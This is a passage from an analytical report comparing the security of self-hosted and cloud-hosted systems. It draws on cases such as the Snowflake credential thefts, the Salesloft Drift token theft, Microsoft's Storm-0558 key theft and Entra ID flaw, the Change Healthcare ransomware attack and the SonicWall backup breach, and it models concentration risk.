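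Faster discovery makes quick patching more valuable if attackers also speed up. Suppose attackers need 60 days after an announcement to exploit a flaw. A self-hoster with the median lag of 43 days patches in time, and a host that patches in one day gives its customers no extra protection. If attackers need only one day, the self-hoster is exposed for 42 days, while the host's customers still aren't exposed. Verizon believes AI is cutting attackers' time from months to hours. BeyondTrust's attackers started within a day of the code's publication, but the PHP flaws took more work to exploit, so Verizon's claim may hold mainly for flaws that are easy to exploit.

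The number of fixes matters as well as the speed. If a clinic's part-time technician can install four fixes a month, three new ones a month are manageable, but six would add two to the backlog every month, or 24 after a year. A host with a thousand clinics on the same software installs each fix once for all of them, or at least automates the repetition. The decline Verizon reports, from 38% to 26%, looks like such a backlog forming. Help Net Security notes that the underlying data predate the recent surge in AI-assisted discovery, so the next edition could well be worse.

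Self-hosters can avoid some of this by turning on automatic updates, if the vendor offers them and the updates don't break anything. AI can also search a hosting provider's own code as easily as the code that vendors sell, which would add to the flaws found in hosted services.

Central patching also can't begin until defenders know about the flaw. In April 2026, web hosts learned of a critical flaw in cPanel, the control panel that many of their customers use to manage websites. Hosts blocked access to the panel across their networks on 28 April, some of them within hours, while customers' websites and email kept running (Webhosting.today, 2026). But the host KnownHost later found signs of attempts to exploit the flaw from 23 February, according to a follow-up by Webhosting.today. For about 64 days, attackers had a way into servers whose operators had no fix to install and no reason to check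 for intrusions.

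## Which failures stay with the customer after a move to hosting?

Even a host that can patch PHP within a day can't protect a customer whose employee reuses a stolen password. Accounts, permissions and data remain the customer's job in every column of the earlier table of duties, including the one for finished hosted software. If the clinic moves to webmail and an online booking service, its staff still decide who can log in, what each person can see, which outside apps can connect and which files are public. Since 2024, criminals have exploited these decisions in campaigns against hundreds of organisations.

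### Stolen passwords at Snowflake

Snowflake runs a hosted service where companies store and analyse large amounts of data. In spring 2024, criminals logged in to customers' accounts with valid passwords, copied the data, tried to extort its owners and offered it for sale. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that helped Snowflake investigate, traced most of the passwords to infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved logins from an infected computer. According to TechTarget's *Mandiant* (2024), the infected computers didn't belong to Snowflake and were often personal. Some of the passwords dated back to 2020.

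Mandiant found the same three weaknesses in the customers' accounts. The accounts didn't require a second login factor, such as a code from a phone app. The stolen passwords still worked, though many had gone unchanged for as long as four years. The customers hadn't restricted logins to trusted locations such as their own offices. Fixing any one of these weaknesses would probably have stopped an attacker who had only an old password.

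The attacks began by 14 April, and Snowflake learned of them on 23 May, 39 days later. Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 organisations that their data might be exposed, and Mandiant said that the attackers had got into more than 100 customers' accounts. Snowflake had 9,822 customers at the end of April, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so the attackers reached at least 1% of customers, and about 1.7% received a warning. The 165 figure is often reported as a count of victims. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025), for example, says that criminals stole data from at least 165 organisations by hacking into Snowflake's systems. Mandiant did not find that all of those organisations had data stolen, or that the attackers had hacked into Snowflake's own systems.

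### Who could have stopped it

Snowflake denied from the start that a flaw, misconfiguration or breach of its platform had caused the thefts, and the investigators agreed. They did find that an attacker had used stolen credentials to enter a former Snowflake employee's demo accounts, which also lacked a second factor. Snowflake said these accounts held no sensitive data and were not connected to its production systems.

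Security experts told CIO Dive that Snowflake's position had some merit under shared responsibility, but several also criticised its design. Ofer Maor, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, said Snowflake left each user to decide whether to enrol in multi-factor authentication. Administrators couldn't require it, although most hosted business services let them. Even a careful customer could therefore end up with unprotected accounts, unless it moved staff to a separate login system or restricted logins by location.

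Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos argued that hosts should remove the insecure option, because many organisations will choose it if they can. Kaustubh Medhe of Cyble, another security company, worried that putting too much accountability on vendors would weaken everyone else's sense of responsibility. Charlie Winckless, a Gartner analyst, argued that the client stays accountable but the provider should supply secure defaults, since its clients may not be security practitioners.

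A host also has information that its customers lack. Mandiant and Snowflake found that at least 79.7% of the accounts the attackers used had previously had credentials exposed. Most customers had no easy way to know this, but a host can search collections of stolen passwords once for all its customers and see which of their users lack a second factor. Snowflake now says it looks for its users' leaked passwords and takes steps to protect the accounts. If it had done so before April 2024, it might have blocked most of these logins, depending on how many of the passwords were in collections Snowflake could obtain.

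The courts haven't settled who was at fault. In October 2025, a federal judge in Montana refused to dismiss consumer lawsuits against Snowflake and several of its customers, according to MLex's *US data breach lawsuits against Snowflake, Ticketmaster move forward* (2025). The ruling only allowed the claims to proceed, leaving open the possibility that a host and its customer are both liable for the same theft. That December, the court dismissed one group's claims against Snowflake at both sides' request.

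### Making the second factor compulsory

Snowflake said in June 2024 that it planned to require stronger protection, and it then changed its defaults in stages. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* gives the dates for 2025 and 2026.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Administrators can require a second factor for everyone in their account |
| October 2024 | New customer accounts require it by default for human users, and new passwords need 14 characters instead of 8 |
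| September 2025 to January 2026 | Everyone who logs in to Snowflake's own web interface with a password needs it |
| May to July 2026 | All new human users need it whatever program they connect from, and new automated users can't have passwords |
| August to October 2026 | The same rules apply to existing users |

The last stage of Snowflake's block on password-only logins came more than two years after the thefts. In December 2024, the company had promised to block these logins by November 2025, but it later set a final date of August 2026 and then moved it to October, saying that customers had found the schedule too complex. Customers had often connected reporting tools and automated programs that logged in with just a password, and a sudden change would have cut off those connections. Hosts keep old versions of PHP available for the same reason.

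Because of the delay, an existing user who had to give a second factor on the web could still connect from a reporting tool with only a password until the last stage. An attacker with the password could presumably do the same. The rules also exempt trial accounts and "reader" accounts.

Snowflake would be a good test of what requiring a second login factor achieves, because the same customers used the same service before and after the change. But the company declined to tell Cybersecurity Dive how many customers used a second factor or how many still logged in without one, so nobody outside Snowflake can calculate how much protection the requirement added, let alone how many thefts it prevented.

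In February 2022, Google said that it had turned on a second login step for more than 150 million people and that hijackings of their accounts had fallen by 50%. It didn't publish the underlying rates. Google had started with accounts that were already set up to receive the extra prompt, and their owners were probably more careful than average, so the effect on everyone else could be larger or smaller. The result also applies to personal accounts, where criminals have less to gain than from a company's database. Still, a protection that halves hijackings across 150 million accounts prevents far more of them than advice that few people follow.

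The remaining half shows that a second factor isn't a complete defence. SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* points out that it protects only the login, so attackers can bypass it by stealing the session token that a service issues after login.

### Connected apps that hold the keys

Hosted services issue similar passes to each other. For example, many companies keep their customer records in Salesforce, a hosted service. To let another program use those records, an administrator approves the connection and Salesforce issues a token, a secret string that lets the program in without a password. The program's owner stores the token, and anyone who steals it can do whatever the administrator allowed the program to do.

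One such program was Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites, owned by the sales software company Salesloft. SecurityWeek reports that an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025. The intruder then entered Drift's systems on AWS and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that between 8 and 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, including user lists and support cases. The attacker then searched the exports for more credentials, such as AWS keys, passwords and Snowflake tokens. Support cases can contain these because customers sometimes paste them in when asking for help. Google told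 The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Central control of the tokens let them shut the attacker out of every customer's Salesforce account at once, but the known thefts had ended two days earlier. Customers still had to replace any passwords in the stolen data, so they needed to know that they had lost it. Salesloft's 20 August notice asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention that the tokens had been stolen, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Google made the theft public on 26 August. On 28 August, it warned that the attacker had also used Drift's tokens to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes, and that customers should treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised.

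The customers hadn't made an obvious mistake, since they had approved a genuine product for a normal purpose and couldn't see inside Salesloft's systems. But they had decided how much Drift could read, and Larsen and colleagues advised them to limit session length, review their connected apps and search their own records for stored passwords. A company that had let Drift read only sales contacts would have lost less than one that also let it read support cases.

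In another version of the attack, the customer's own staff made the mistake. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) describes how the criminal group ShinyHunters tricked employees into approving a malicious copy of Salesforce's Data Loader, a tool for moving records in bulk. The group later targeted companies whose products connect to Salesforce, including Salesloft, Gainsight and Klue. SC Media mentions up to 700 victims over the year-long campaign, which is no more than Google's figure for Drift alone, so many of the organisations Google counted may not have lost data.

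Customers with security expertise were affected too. Klue, which gathers information about its clients' competitors, noticed an intruder on 12 June 2026 (Millward, 2026, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*). By 22 June, at least five cybersecurity companies had confirmed that the breach affected them (Poireault, 2026, *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*). These companies probably manage their own passwords better than most, but that doesn't protect a token that another company holds.

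### Permissions and public data

Customers can still grant excessive permissions after a move to hosting. In 2019, a former Amazon employee copied data about roughly 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada from storage that the bank Capital One rented from AWS. Capital One had misconfigured a firewall on a rented server, which let her obtain the server's credentials. Those credentials gave access to far more of the bank's files than a firewall needed. A US regulator fined Capital One $80 million. Two senators also asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon, because AWS's way of giving credentials to servers had made the attack easier. AWS introduced a safer method that November, but customers had to choose to require it.

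A similar argument broke out in 2026 over Experience Cloud, Salesforce's product for building websites and customer portals. Anonymous visitors to a site share one "guest user" profile, and the company that owns the site decides what that profile can read. If the clinic built its booking site on Experience Cloud and let guests read its contact records, a stranger could download patients' details without logging in.

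Salesforce's *Protecting Your Data* (March 2026) warned that criminals were scanning many of these sites for such mistakes. They had adapted Aura Inspector, a tool Mandiant wrote to find exposed records, so that it also copied them. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, identifies the group as ShinyHunters and says it used the data for extortion and for scam calls to firms' staff and clients. The group claims to have hit about 400 websites and 100 large organisations, according to SecurityBuzz's *Cybercrime Group Targets Salesforce Misconfigurations*. Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate, so the real numbers may be lower.

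Salesforce said that its platform was secure and that the affected customers had set permissions contrary to its guidance. But in the same notice it recommended nine changes, some of which concern its own defaults. Site members can see each other's real names unless the customer turns on nicknames. For customers that joined before spring 2022, a tool for hiding personal details may leave addresses and mobile numbers visible. Salesforce also has no automated check for what guests can read in records such as contacts and support cases, so customers have to check each field themselves.

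Salesforce said the most effective of the nine changes was to stop guests from using the interface that the attackers were querying. Salesforce could presumably have made this change itself on sites that didn't need the interface. It could also have found the exposed sites, since the attackers found them from outside. But some companies use guest access deliberately, and a host can't always tell a public price list from a private one. Salesforce advises customers to start with no guest access and restore only what their tests show the site needs, which suggests that switching it off everywhere would break some sites.

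### How long customers take

Customers often leave these problems unfixed after they are found. Verizon's 2026 report tracked security problems in the cloud accounts of third parties, meaning companies that supply other organisations. Only 23% of these companies had fully fixed missing or badly set-up multi-factor authentication, although half of those findings were closed within a month. Closing half of the findings about weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months.

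The 23% and the one-month figure are compatible because "fully" is as strict here as in Verizon's patching figures. A company with four findings and a 70% chance of fixing each one has only a 24% chance of fixing all four. But one forgotten administrator account can be enough for an attacker, so the stricter measure is more relevant. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* cites the full Verizon report's finding that 37% of organisations had at least one administrator account on rented infrastructure with its second factor turned off.

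Permissions probably take longer to fix than logins because each one needs a decision. A missing second factor is easy to see, but judging whether a receptionist needs access to the billing records requires knowing her job. Removing the wrong permission also stops her from working, while leaving an unnecessary one has no visible effect. A host can't easily make these decisions for its customers, so better defaults will probably help more with logins than with permissions.

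Verizon's figures don't compare these companies with companies that run their own systems, where permissions may be just as untidy. The figures are also about suppliers, so the clinic may depend on how well its booking company manages its own AWS account.

### Is nearly every failure the customer's?

Hosts used the same reasoning about Snowflake and Experience Cloud as Gartner did when it forecast that customers would be at fault in 95% of cloud security failures. A share that high could be accurate and still be little help in judging whether hosting works. Suppose self-hosters have 200 breaches a year, half from unpatched software and half from badly managed accounts. If they all move to a host that prevents 95 of the 100 software breaches and none of the others, 105 breaches remain. Customers are now responsible for about 95% of them, although hosting has nearly halved the total.

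The share of failures that stay with the customer also depends on how the contract divides the duties. If a host makes two-factor authentication optional, a theft through a stolen password counts as the customer's failure, but if the host requires it and an attacker finds a way around it, the same theft may count as the host's. A host can therefore keep a clean record by leaving difficult jobs to its customers. Hosts can fairly reply that only customers know who should see their data, and that a customer who ignores a free protection bears some blame.

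To reduce breaches, we need to know who can prevent them with the least effort, regardless of who is legally to blame. For the Snowflake thefts, that was probably Snowflake, which could change one login system, whereas 9,822 customers would each have had to act separately. Customers still had to adapt their own programs to the change, as Snowflake's slow schedule reflects. The customer usually knows better which permissions are excessive, and the host can help most by denying all access by default.

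### New breaches or old ones in a new place

Careless password habits might have led to breaches at many of the companies that lost data through Snowflake even if they had kept the data on their own networks. Infostealers copy every password saved on a computer, including those for an office VPN. According to CIO Dive, attackers used stolen but valid logins in almost 40% of the 2023 ransomware attacks for which Mandiant could identify the way in.

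However, hosting removed a barrier to using stolen passwords. A company's own database usually sits inside its network, so a thief with only the database password has to get into the network first. Anyone on the internet could reach a Snowflake account unless the customer had restricted logins by location. Attackers could also use the same method on every customer. These differences probably let criminals breach some companies with passwords that would otherwise have been useless.

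The extra breaches were modest in number compared with the total. If none of the roughly 100 break-ins at Snowflake would have happened otherwise, they added about one percentage point to its customers' risk that year. That is a sixth of Coalition's 2024 claims rate for its largest customers, although its claims include many small frauds and the two groups of companies differ. Much of the data also belonged to millions of consumers, and a count of companies leaves out their losses.

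The exposures in Salesforce portals look more like a replacement for failures that also happen with self-hosting. Companies that run their own web servers also leave private data open, as the scans of self-hosted message servers showed, and a company that needed a customer portal would have had to set permissions on it wherever it ran. Hosting made the mistake easier to find, because hundreds of sites built on the same product expose data in the same way and one tool can search them all.

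The Drift thefts are the hardest to explain as breaches that would also have happened under self-hosting. A company that kept customer records on its own network would have had less reason to give a chatbot supplier a key that worked from anywhere. Some self-hosters give suppliers this kind of access, as the schools that ran PowerSchool on their own servers discovered. But connecting hosted services takes only a few clicks, so companies accumulate many more of these keys, and each one adds another supplier whose security they can't check.

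## What happens when the host itself is breached?

The Drift thefts put hundreds of companies at risk because one supplier held tokens for all of them. A host that runs its customers' software and stores their data holds far more. Whether customers are still better off with a host depends on how often intruders break into hosts and how many customers they reach each time.

### Many small losses or one large one

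In an invented example, 1,000 firms run their own systems, and each has a 2% chance of a breach in any year, for an average of 20 breaches a year in total. They all move to the same host, which takes over patching and monitoring. Their own mistakes, such as reused passwords, now cause an average of 10 breaches a year. But there is also a 0.5% chance each year that intruders break into the host and reach all 1,000 customers, which adds an average of five breaches and brings the total to 15.

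In 199 years out of 200, the 1,000 hosted firms have about 10 breaches, half as many as when they hosted themselves. In the other year, the host is breached, and all 1,000 firms are breached at once. A study that missed the bad year would find that hosting halves breaches, when on average it cuts them by a quarter.

Hosting reduces the average number of breaches as long as

*h* × *b* < *p* − *q*

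where *p* is a firm's yearly chance of a breach when it hosts itself (2%), *q* is the chance that remains from its own mistakes after the move (1%), *h* is the host's chance of a breach, and *b* is the share of customers that such a breach reaches. If a breach reaches everyone, *b* is 1 and hosting stops winning once *h* passes about 1%. If the host isolates its customers so well that a breach reaches only a tenth of them, *h* can rise to 10%. The number of customers doesn't appear in the formula, so a host with a million customers passes or fails the same test as one with a thousand.

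This test assumes that a breach with a thousand victims does a thousand times as much damage as a breach with one, but it may do more. If one clinic's systems are down, its patients can go to the clinic next door, unless the same failure has hit both. Specialists who clean up after breaches would also be in short supply. Some damage may grow more slowly than the number of victims, because one investigation can serve every victim of a breach at a host and criminals can exploit only a limited number of stolen records. The table shows how the example changes if damage grows faster than the number of victims.

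| Damage from ten times as many victims | Average damage with the host, relative to self-hosting | Host's yearly breach chance at which hosting stops winning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 0.75 | 1% |
| 16 times as much | 0.99 | 0.5% |
| 100 times as much | 12 | 0.03% |

In the middle row, a modest penalty for size removes nearly all of the gain. In the last row, the host would have to limit breaches to one in about 3,200 years, and no host has existed long enough to demonstrate that.

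Like the earlier example of the hundred clinics, this one treats self-hosters' breaches as unrelated. The Akira attacks showed that this assumption is too favorable to self-hosting.

### A stolen key at Microsoft

The best-documented breach of a large host is probably the theft of mail from Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, in May and June 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written for the US government, attributes it to the group Storm-0558, which investigators link to China. The group entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

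After a user logs in, Microsoft issues a token signed with a secret key, and the mail system accepts any token with a valid signature. Storm-0558 had obtained one of these keys and signed its own tokens, so it didn't need anyone's password. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for personal accounts, and it should not have worked on government mailboxes, but it did because of a flaw in the mail system's checks. Together, the key and the flaw gave access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

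Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. Its staff still replaced keys for personal accounts by hand, and they stopped entirely in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. No alert told the responsible teams that an old key was still active.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023, its security staff saw unusual access to its mail, and the next day a detection rule they had written raised several alerts. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive licence. Without that log, the theft could have gone on longer, and many of the other victims may have had no way to detect it.

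The department alerted Microsoft on 16 June but had no way to cancel the key. Between 21 and 24 June, the intruders got into six more department accounts. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June and had cleared the remaining credentials derived from it by 27 June. This shut the group out everywhere, and it almost immediately went back to phishing, tricking users one at a time. Microsoft also searched its own records for other victims and found 21 more organisations. If each organisation had run its own mail server, no single fix or search could have covered them all.

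The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. It criticised the company for relying on a customer to spot the theft and for leaving a mistaken public explanation uncorrected for six months. Microsoft had said that the key probably leaked in a crash report, but it had no evidence of this and, nine months after the discovery, still didn't know how the group had got the key.

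The Board's verdict applies more to Microsoft than to hosting in general, because the Board found that other large hosts had controls Microsoft lacked. But customers couldn't have compared those controls before choosing a host. The 2021 flaws in Exchange favoured hosting because they affected only the copies that organisations ran themselves, but this attack on the same product exploited a weakness in Microsoft's hosted service.

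The key could open almost any mailbox, but the attackers used it on few victims, presumably because spies want particular people's mail. A ransomware gang with the same key would have had a strong incentive to use it on as many customers as possible. Even so, a breach of a few mailboxes can do a government severe harm, which the invented example doesn't reflect because it counts every victim equally.

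### A flaw that could have reached almost everyone

Microsoft launched a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, a few months after the theft and before the Board published its verdict. Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen the company make a significant effort to improve its foundations. But according to Practical 365, the programme missed a flaw that could have caused a much larger breach.

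*One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes a flaw in Entra ID, which manages logins and permissions for organisations that use Microsoft's hosted services. Each organisation has a separate area called a tenant. Microsoft's services used undocumented "Actor tokens" to act on users' behalf when communicating with each other, and an old interface accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. With a token from his own test tenant, Mollema could act as any user in another tenant.

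The only other information an attacker would have needed was the target's tenant number, which is public, and the internal number of any user there. Microsoft assigned these user numbers in sequence, so an attacker could have guessed one within minutes or hours. The attacker could then have looked up the administrators, acted as one of them and taken over the tenant, including its email and files.

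Tenants often contain guest accounts for people from other organisations, and these accounts revealed the guests' user numbers in their home tenants. An attacker could therefore have moved from one organisation to the next. Mollema estimated that an attacker with a single token could have gathered within minutes the information needed to compromise most of the world's tenants. He tested the individual steps only on his own tenants.

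Customers could not have protected themselves by changing their settings, because the tokens bypassed their access rules. Reading users' details through the old interface left no record in the victim's logs, although changing data usually left one.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later, without customers having to do anything. By comparison, organisations in Verizon's data typically take 43 days to install a fix. In August, Microsoft also stopped outsiders from obtaining such tokens for the old interface. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241*, the flaw's entry in a public catalogue, lists the highest possible severity score, 10.

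Microsoft found no sign in its records that anyone had abused the flaw. Customers cannot check this themselves, at least for reading data, because their own logs would not have recorded such access. SecurityWeek argued that Microsoft's notice, which told customers they needed to take no action, disguised how much harm a hostile government could have done.

In the invented example, this would be a bad year that didn't happen, and it is hard to know how to count it. A researcher found the flaw first, perhaps because researchers study Microsoft's products closely, or perhaps by luck. If hosts have one disaster for every ten near misses, the near misses are a better guide to *h* than the short list of disasters. But hosts don't always publish flaws that customers needn't fix, as the Cyber Safety Review Board noted, so outsiders can't count the near misses.

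### Central failures that reach self-hosters

Organisations that run their own systems can still depend on a central service for one essential task. Change Healthcare is a clearinghouse that passes insurance claims and payments between American healthcare providers and insurers. A hospital could keep its patient records on its own servers and still need Change to get paid.

*Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024) describes the attack on Change from the perspective of the chief executive of its owner, UnitedHealth Group. On 12 February 2024, criminals used stolen credentials to log in to a remote-access portal that had no second login factor. They copied data and, nine days after logging in, deployed ransomware. UnitedHealth did not know how they had got in, so it disconnected Change's data centres to stop the attack from spreading. This left Change's customers without service, including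 those whose own security was excellent.

Attackers got into Change Healthcare through a remote-access system without a second authentication factor, a weakness insurers routinely see at small companies. The same mistake at a clinic would have hurt one clinic, but Change handles 15 billion transactions a year and touches one in three patient records, according to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness*. Change's final count of people whose data the attack affected was 192.7 million, though TechTarget reports that the company couldn't remove every duplicate.

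AHA (2024) surveyed about 1,000 hospitals between 9 and 12 March, almost three weeks after the shutdown. Of these, 94% reported a financial impact and 74% an effect on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment. A third said the attack had disrupted more than half of their revenue. Hospitals that suffered most may have been more likely to answer, and the association was in a public dispute with UnitedHealth about how serious the attack was.

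Witty stressed that Change processed only about 6% of all healthcare payments. Hospitals could still lose heavily because many also used Change to submit claims, and insurers don't pay claims they never receive. By 7 March, 99% of the pharmacies that had used Change could process claims again, but on 1 May payments were still at 86% of their earlier level. By then UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to providers. Small clinics without cash reserves would have struggled to survive an interruption that long, and few would have had a host rich enough to lend them money.

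Hospitals couldn't have avoided the disruption from the Change Healthcare hack by hosting the clearinghouse themselves. If 1,000 hospitals each connected directly to 100 insurers, they would need 100,000 connections, compared with 1,100 through a clearinghouse. Their only real protection was a second clearinghouse. But 67% of the hospitals surveyed said switching was difficult or very difficult, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *94% of hospitals take financial hit from Change hack*.

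In 2025, a breach at SonicWall affected self-hosters through their firewall backups. The company makes firewalls that customers run at the edge of their own networks, and it offers to store backups of the firewalls' settings on its servers. In early September, it detected suspicious downloads of these files. *SonicWall Releases Advisory for Customers after Security Incident* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says the intruder used brute force, meaning repeated guessing, against SonicWall's customer portal. SonicWall's *Cloud Backup Security Incident Investigation Complete and Strengthened Cyber Resilience* attributes the theft to a group working for a government.

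On 17 September, SonicWall said that the theft affected fewer than 5% of its firewalls. On 8 October, after investigating with Mandiant, it said the intruder had accessed the backup files of every customer that had used the service. The value of *b* in the formula above was therefore 1 for these customers.

Each file is a full copy of a firewall's settings. SonicWall encrypts the passwords and keys inside it, but anyone with the file can read the rest after a simple conversion. In the hosted copies, SonicWall also encrypted the whole file, but it says its system removes this second layer whenever someone downloads a backup. The extra layer would therefore have given little protection against an intruder who used the normal download route, as this one seems to have done.

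SonicWall couldn't repair the damage centrally the way Microsoft had with Entra ID. It published lists of affected devices and marked the ones exposed to the internet as urgent, but customers had to reset the passwords on their own firewalls, so the speed of the fix depended on each customer.

At least one company says it suffered a worse breach as a result. SC Media's *Marquis takes legal action against SonicWall over ransomware intrusion* reports that Marquis, a Texas company that serves banks, accuses SonicWall of exposing settings and emergency passcodes that attackers then used to enter Marquis's network. teiss' *Marquis Software Solutions sues SonicWall over ransomware breach impacting 74 US banks* reports that the Marquis breach was discovered on 14 August, about three weeks before SonicWall says it noticed the downloads. The accusation can be true only if the thief took Marquis's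 file before anyone noticed, which is possible but unproven. SonicWall says the theft was unrelated to the Akira attacks on its firewalls.

If Marquis is right, 74 banks were harmed because a supplier that ran its own firewall used a backup service the banks had probably never heard of. As with PowerSchool, owning the machine didn't keep out an intruder who came in through the vendor.

### Does sharing a vendor raise the risk?

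These cases don't measure how much extra risk comes from using the same vendor as many others. Marti (2024) tries to measure it for American hospitals in *Competition and Cybercrime*, a doctoral thesis chapter that matches the HIMSS database of hospital IT systems with breach reports to the US health department. The data cover 4,211 hospitals, 239 of which had a criminal breach.

The question was whether a hospital is more likely to have a breach in a year when other hospitals with the same electronic records vendor have them. Marti used a hazard model, which estimates how likely a hospital that hasn't yet had a breach is to have one next. In simplified form, it is:

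hazard = baseline hazard × 1.125^*x* × effects of other factors

Here *x* is the percentage of the vendor's other hospital customers that had a criminal breach that year. The hazard is about 12% higher when *x* is one percentage point higher, and about 80% higher when *x* is five points higher. The 12% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 24%.

Marti argues that finding a way into a vendor's software takes attackers a lot of work, but reusing it on the next hospital takes almost none, so they put more effort into popular software. The results partly fit this explanation. Among hospitals with the same vendor, accidental breaches showed no significant link, as we would expect if attackers were the cause. Criminal breaches at other hospitals in the same state or purchasing group also showed no significant link.

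There are good reasons not to rely heavily on the result. Only 138 hospitals had a cyber breach of any kind, so at least 100 of the 239 with a criminal breach seem to have had only physical crimes, such as thefts of equipment or paper. A shared records vendor can't easily explain those crimes. For cyber breaches alone, the estimate was almost the same size but not statistically significant.

Marti also used each vendor's market share as an instrumental variable, the method that Li and colleagues used for cloud storage. The estimate for criminal breaches rose to 2.2 times the hazard per percentage point, but it was too uncertain to rule out no effect. For cyber breaches, the estimate was more than 4,000 times, which Marti calls unbelievable and attributes to the small number of cases.

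The study measures the effect of sharing a vendor, not of hosting. Hospitals that run the same records software on their own servers can still share its flaws. If Marti's result holds, it applies to self-hosters who buy the market leader's product as well as to customers of a hosted service.

The same confusion affects Verizon's widely quoted figure for the share of breaches involving third parties, because readers may mistake its rise for an effect of moving to hosts. The share doubled from 15% to 30% in the 2025 report and reached 48% in the 2026 report, which covers November 2024 to October 2025 according to Help Net Security.

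But a third party here can be a supplier of software that the victim uses, a company that hosts the victim's data, or a vendor connected to the victim's systems, according to a summary at jcmunera.pages.dev. ASIS International reports that Alex Pinto, who leads Verizon's research, confirmed in 2025 that the number includes flaws in vendors' software. By that definition, an organisation breached through its own SharePoint server in July 2025 would apparently count as a third-party case, even though it hosted the software itself.

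In Verizon's 2026 report, attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches. If nearly all of those flaws were in products the victims had bought, and Verizon counted these cases as third-party breaches, they would make up almost two thirds of the 48% of breaches in that category. The share that came through hosts could then be quite small. The insurer At-Bay reports a much lower figure, with 14% of claims beginning at a vendor or client. The difference suggests that the definition of a third-party breach matters a great deal, though insurers also see a different mix of companies.

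### The argument against monoculture

In 2003, the security specialist Dan Geer and six colleagues published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, which compared the world's reliance on Microsoft's software to a field planted with a single crop. Because almost every computer ran Windows, an attack that exploited one flaw could spread to nearly all of them. A more varied mix of software would limit that spread.

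Centralized hosting adds to this concern because customers can share a key as well as code, as Exchange Online's did. Windows users shared code but ran it on separate machines, so an attacker had to reach each machine and each owner could switch theirs off. In the invented example, *h* might also rise with the number of customers, because a host with more data is worth more effort to attack.

The main counterargument is that uniformity also helps defenders. Microsoft closed the Entra ID flaw for everyone in three days because there was only one service to fix. A hundred different identity systems would have had different flaws, and a hundred teams of varying skill would have had to find and fix them. Variety within one organisation can even weaken its security. A clinic that runs two kinds of mail server has twice as many fixes to install, and an attacker needs a flaw in only one of the servers.

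Geer later took a more cautious view. Marti cites a 2020 paper in which Geer, Eric Jardine and Eireann Leverett found that market concentration could either increase or reduce each of three things: threats, vulnerabilities and the impact of attacks.

Suppose the 1,000 firms in the example are split equally among ten hosts, each with a 0.5% chance of a breach that reaches all its customers. The average is still 15 breaches a year. Breaches at hosts become ten times as frequent, but each one reaches 100 firms instead of 1,000. Under the harshest assumption in the table, where ten times as many victims suffer a hundred times the damage, average damage is a seventh of that with one host, but still about 1.7 times that of self-hosting.

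This gain depends on the smaller hosts being as safe as the big one. If each has a 1% chance of a breach, the average returns to 20 and hosting no longer prevents any breaches. The ten hosts must also be independent, which they aren't if they all store their customers' data with the same provider.

Competition can improve security only if customers reward safer hosts, and Marti found little sign of this. Hospitals chose records vendors mostly by following local market leaders and their purchasing groups, and they were no more likely to change vendor after a breach than before it. Staying with a vendor may be reasonable when it wasn't at fault, but it weakens the argument that hosts put security first because they fear losing customers.

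Competing providers also don't help a customer who can't switch to one in time. Change Healthcare had competitors when it was attacked in February 2024, and UnitedHealth sent work to them afterward. Hospitals that had already set up a connection to one of those competitors would probably have coped best.

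## How much harm do outages at managed services do?

The attack on Change Healthcare cut off hospitals' income even though nobody had broken into the hospitals' own systems. Criminals caused that outage, but most large outages have other causes. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. These incidents still belong in a comparison of security records because security covers availability as well as secrecy, and a patient whose doctor can't open their allergy list is at risk whether the cause is a bug or an attack.

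Hosts state availability as a percentage of the year. A service with 99.9% uptime can be down for 0.001 × 8,760 hours, or 8.8 hours a year. At 99% it can be down for 3.7 days, and at 99.99% for 53 minutes. A host that misses its target usually offers a credit on the bill, which wouldn't cover a small clinic's losses from a day of missed appointments.

### An empty address at Amazon

Programs find AWS's DynamoDB database through DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. AWS manages the database's DNS records automatically. One program writes plans listing which machines should receive traffic, and three copies of a second program, running in separate locations, apply them.

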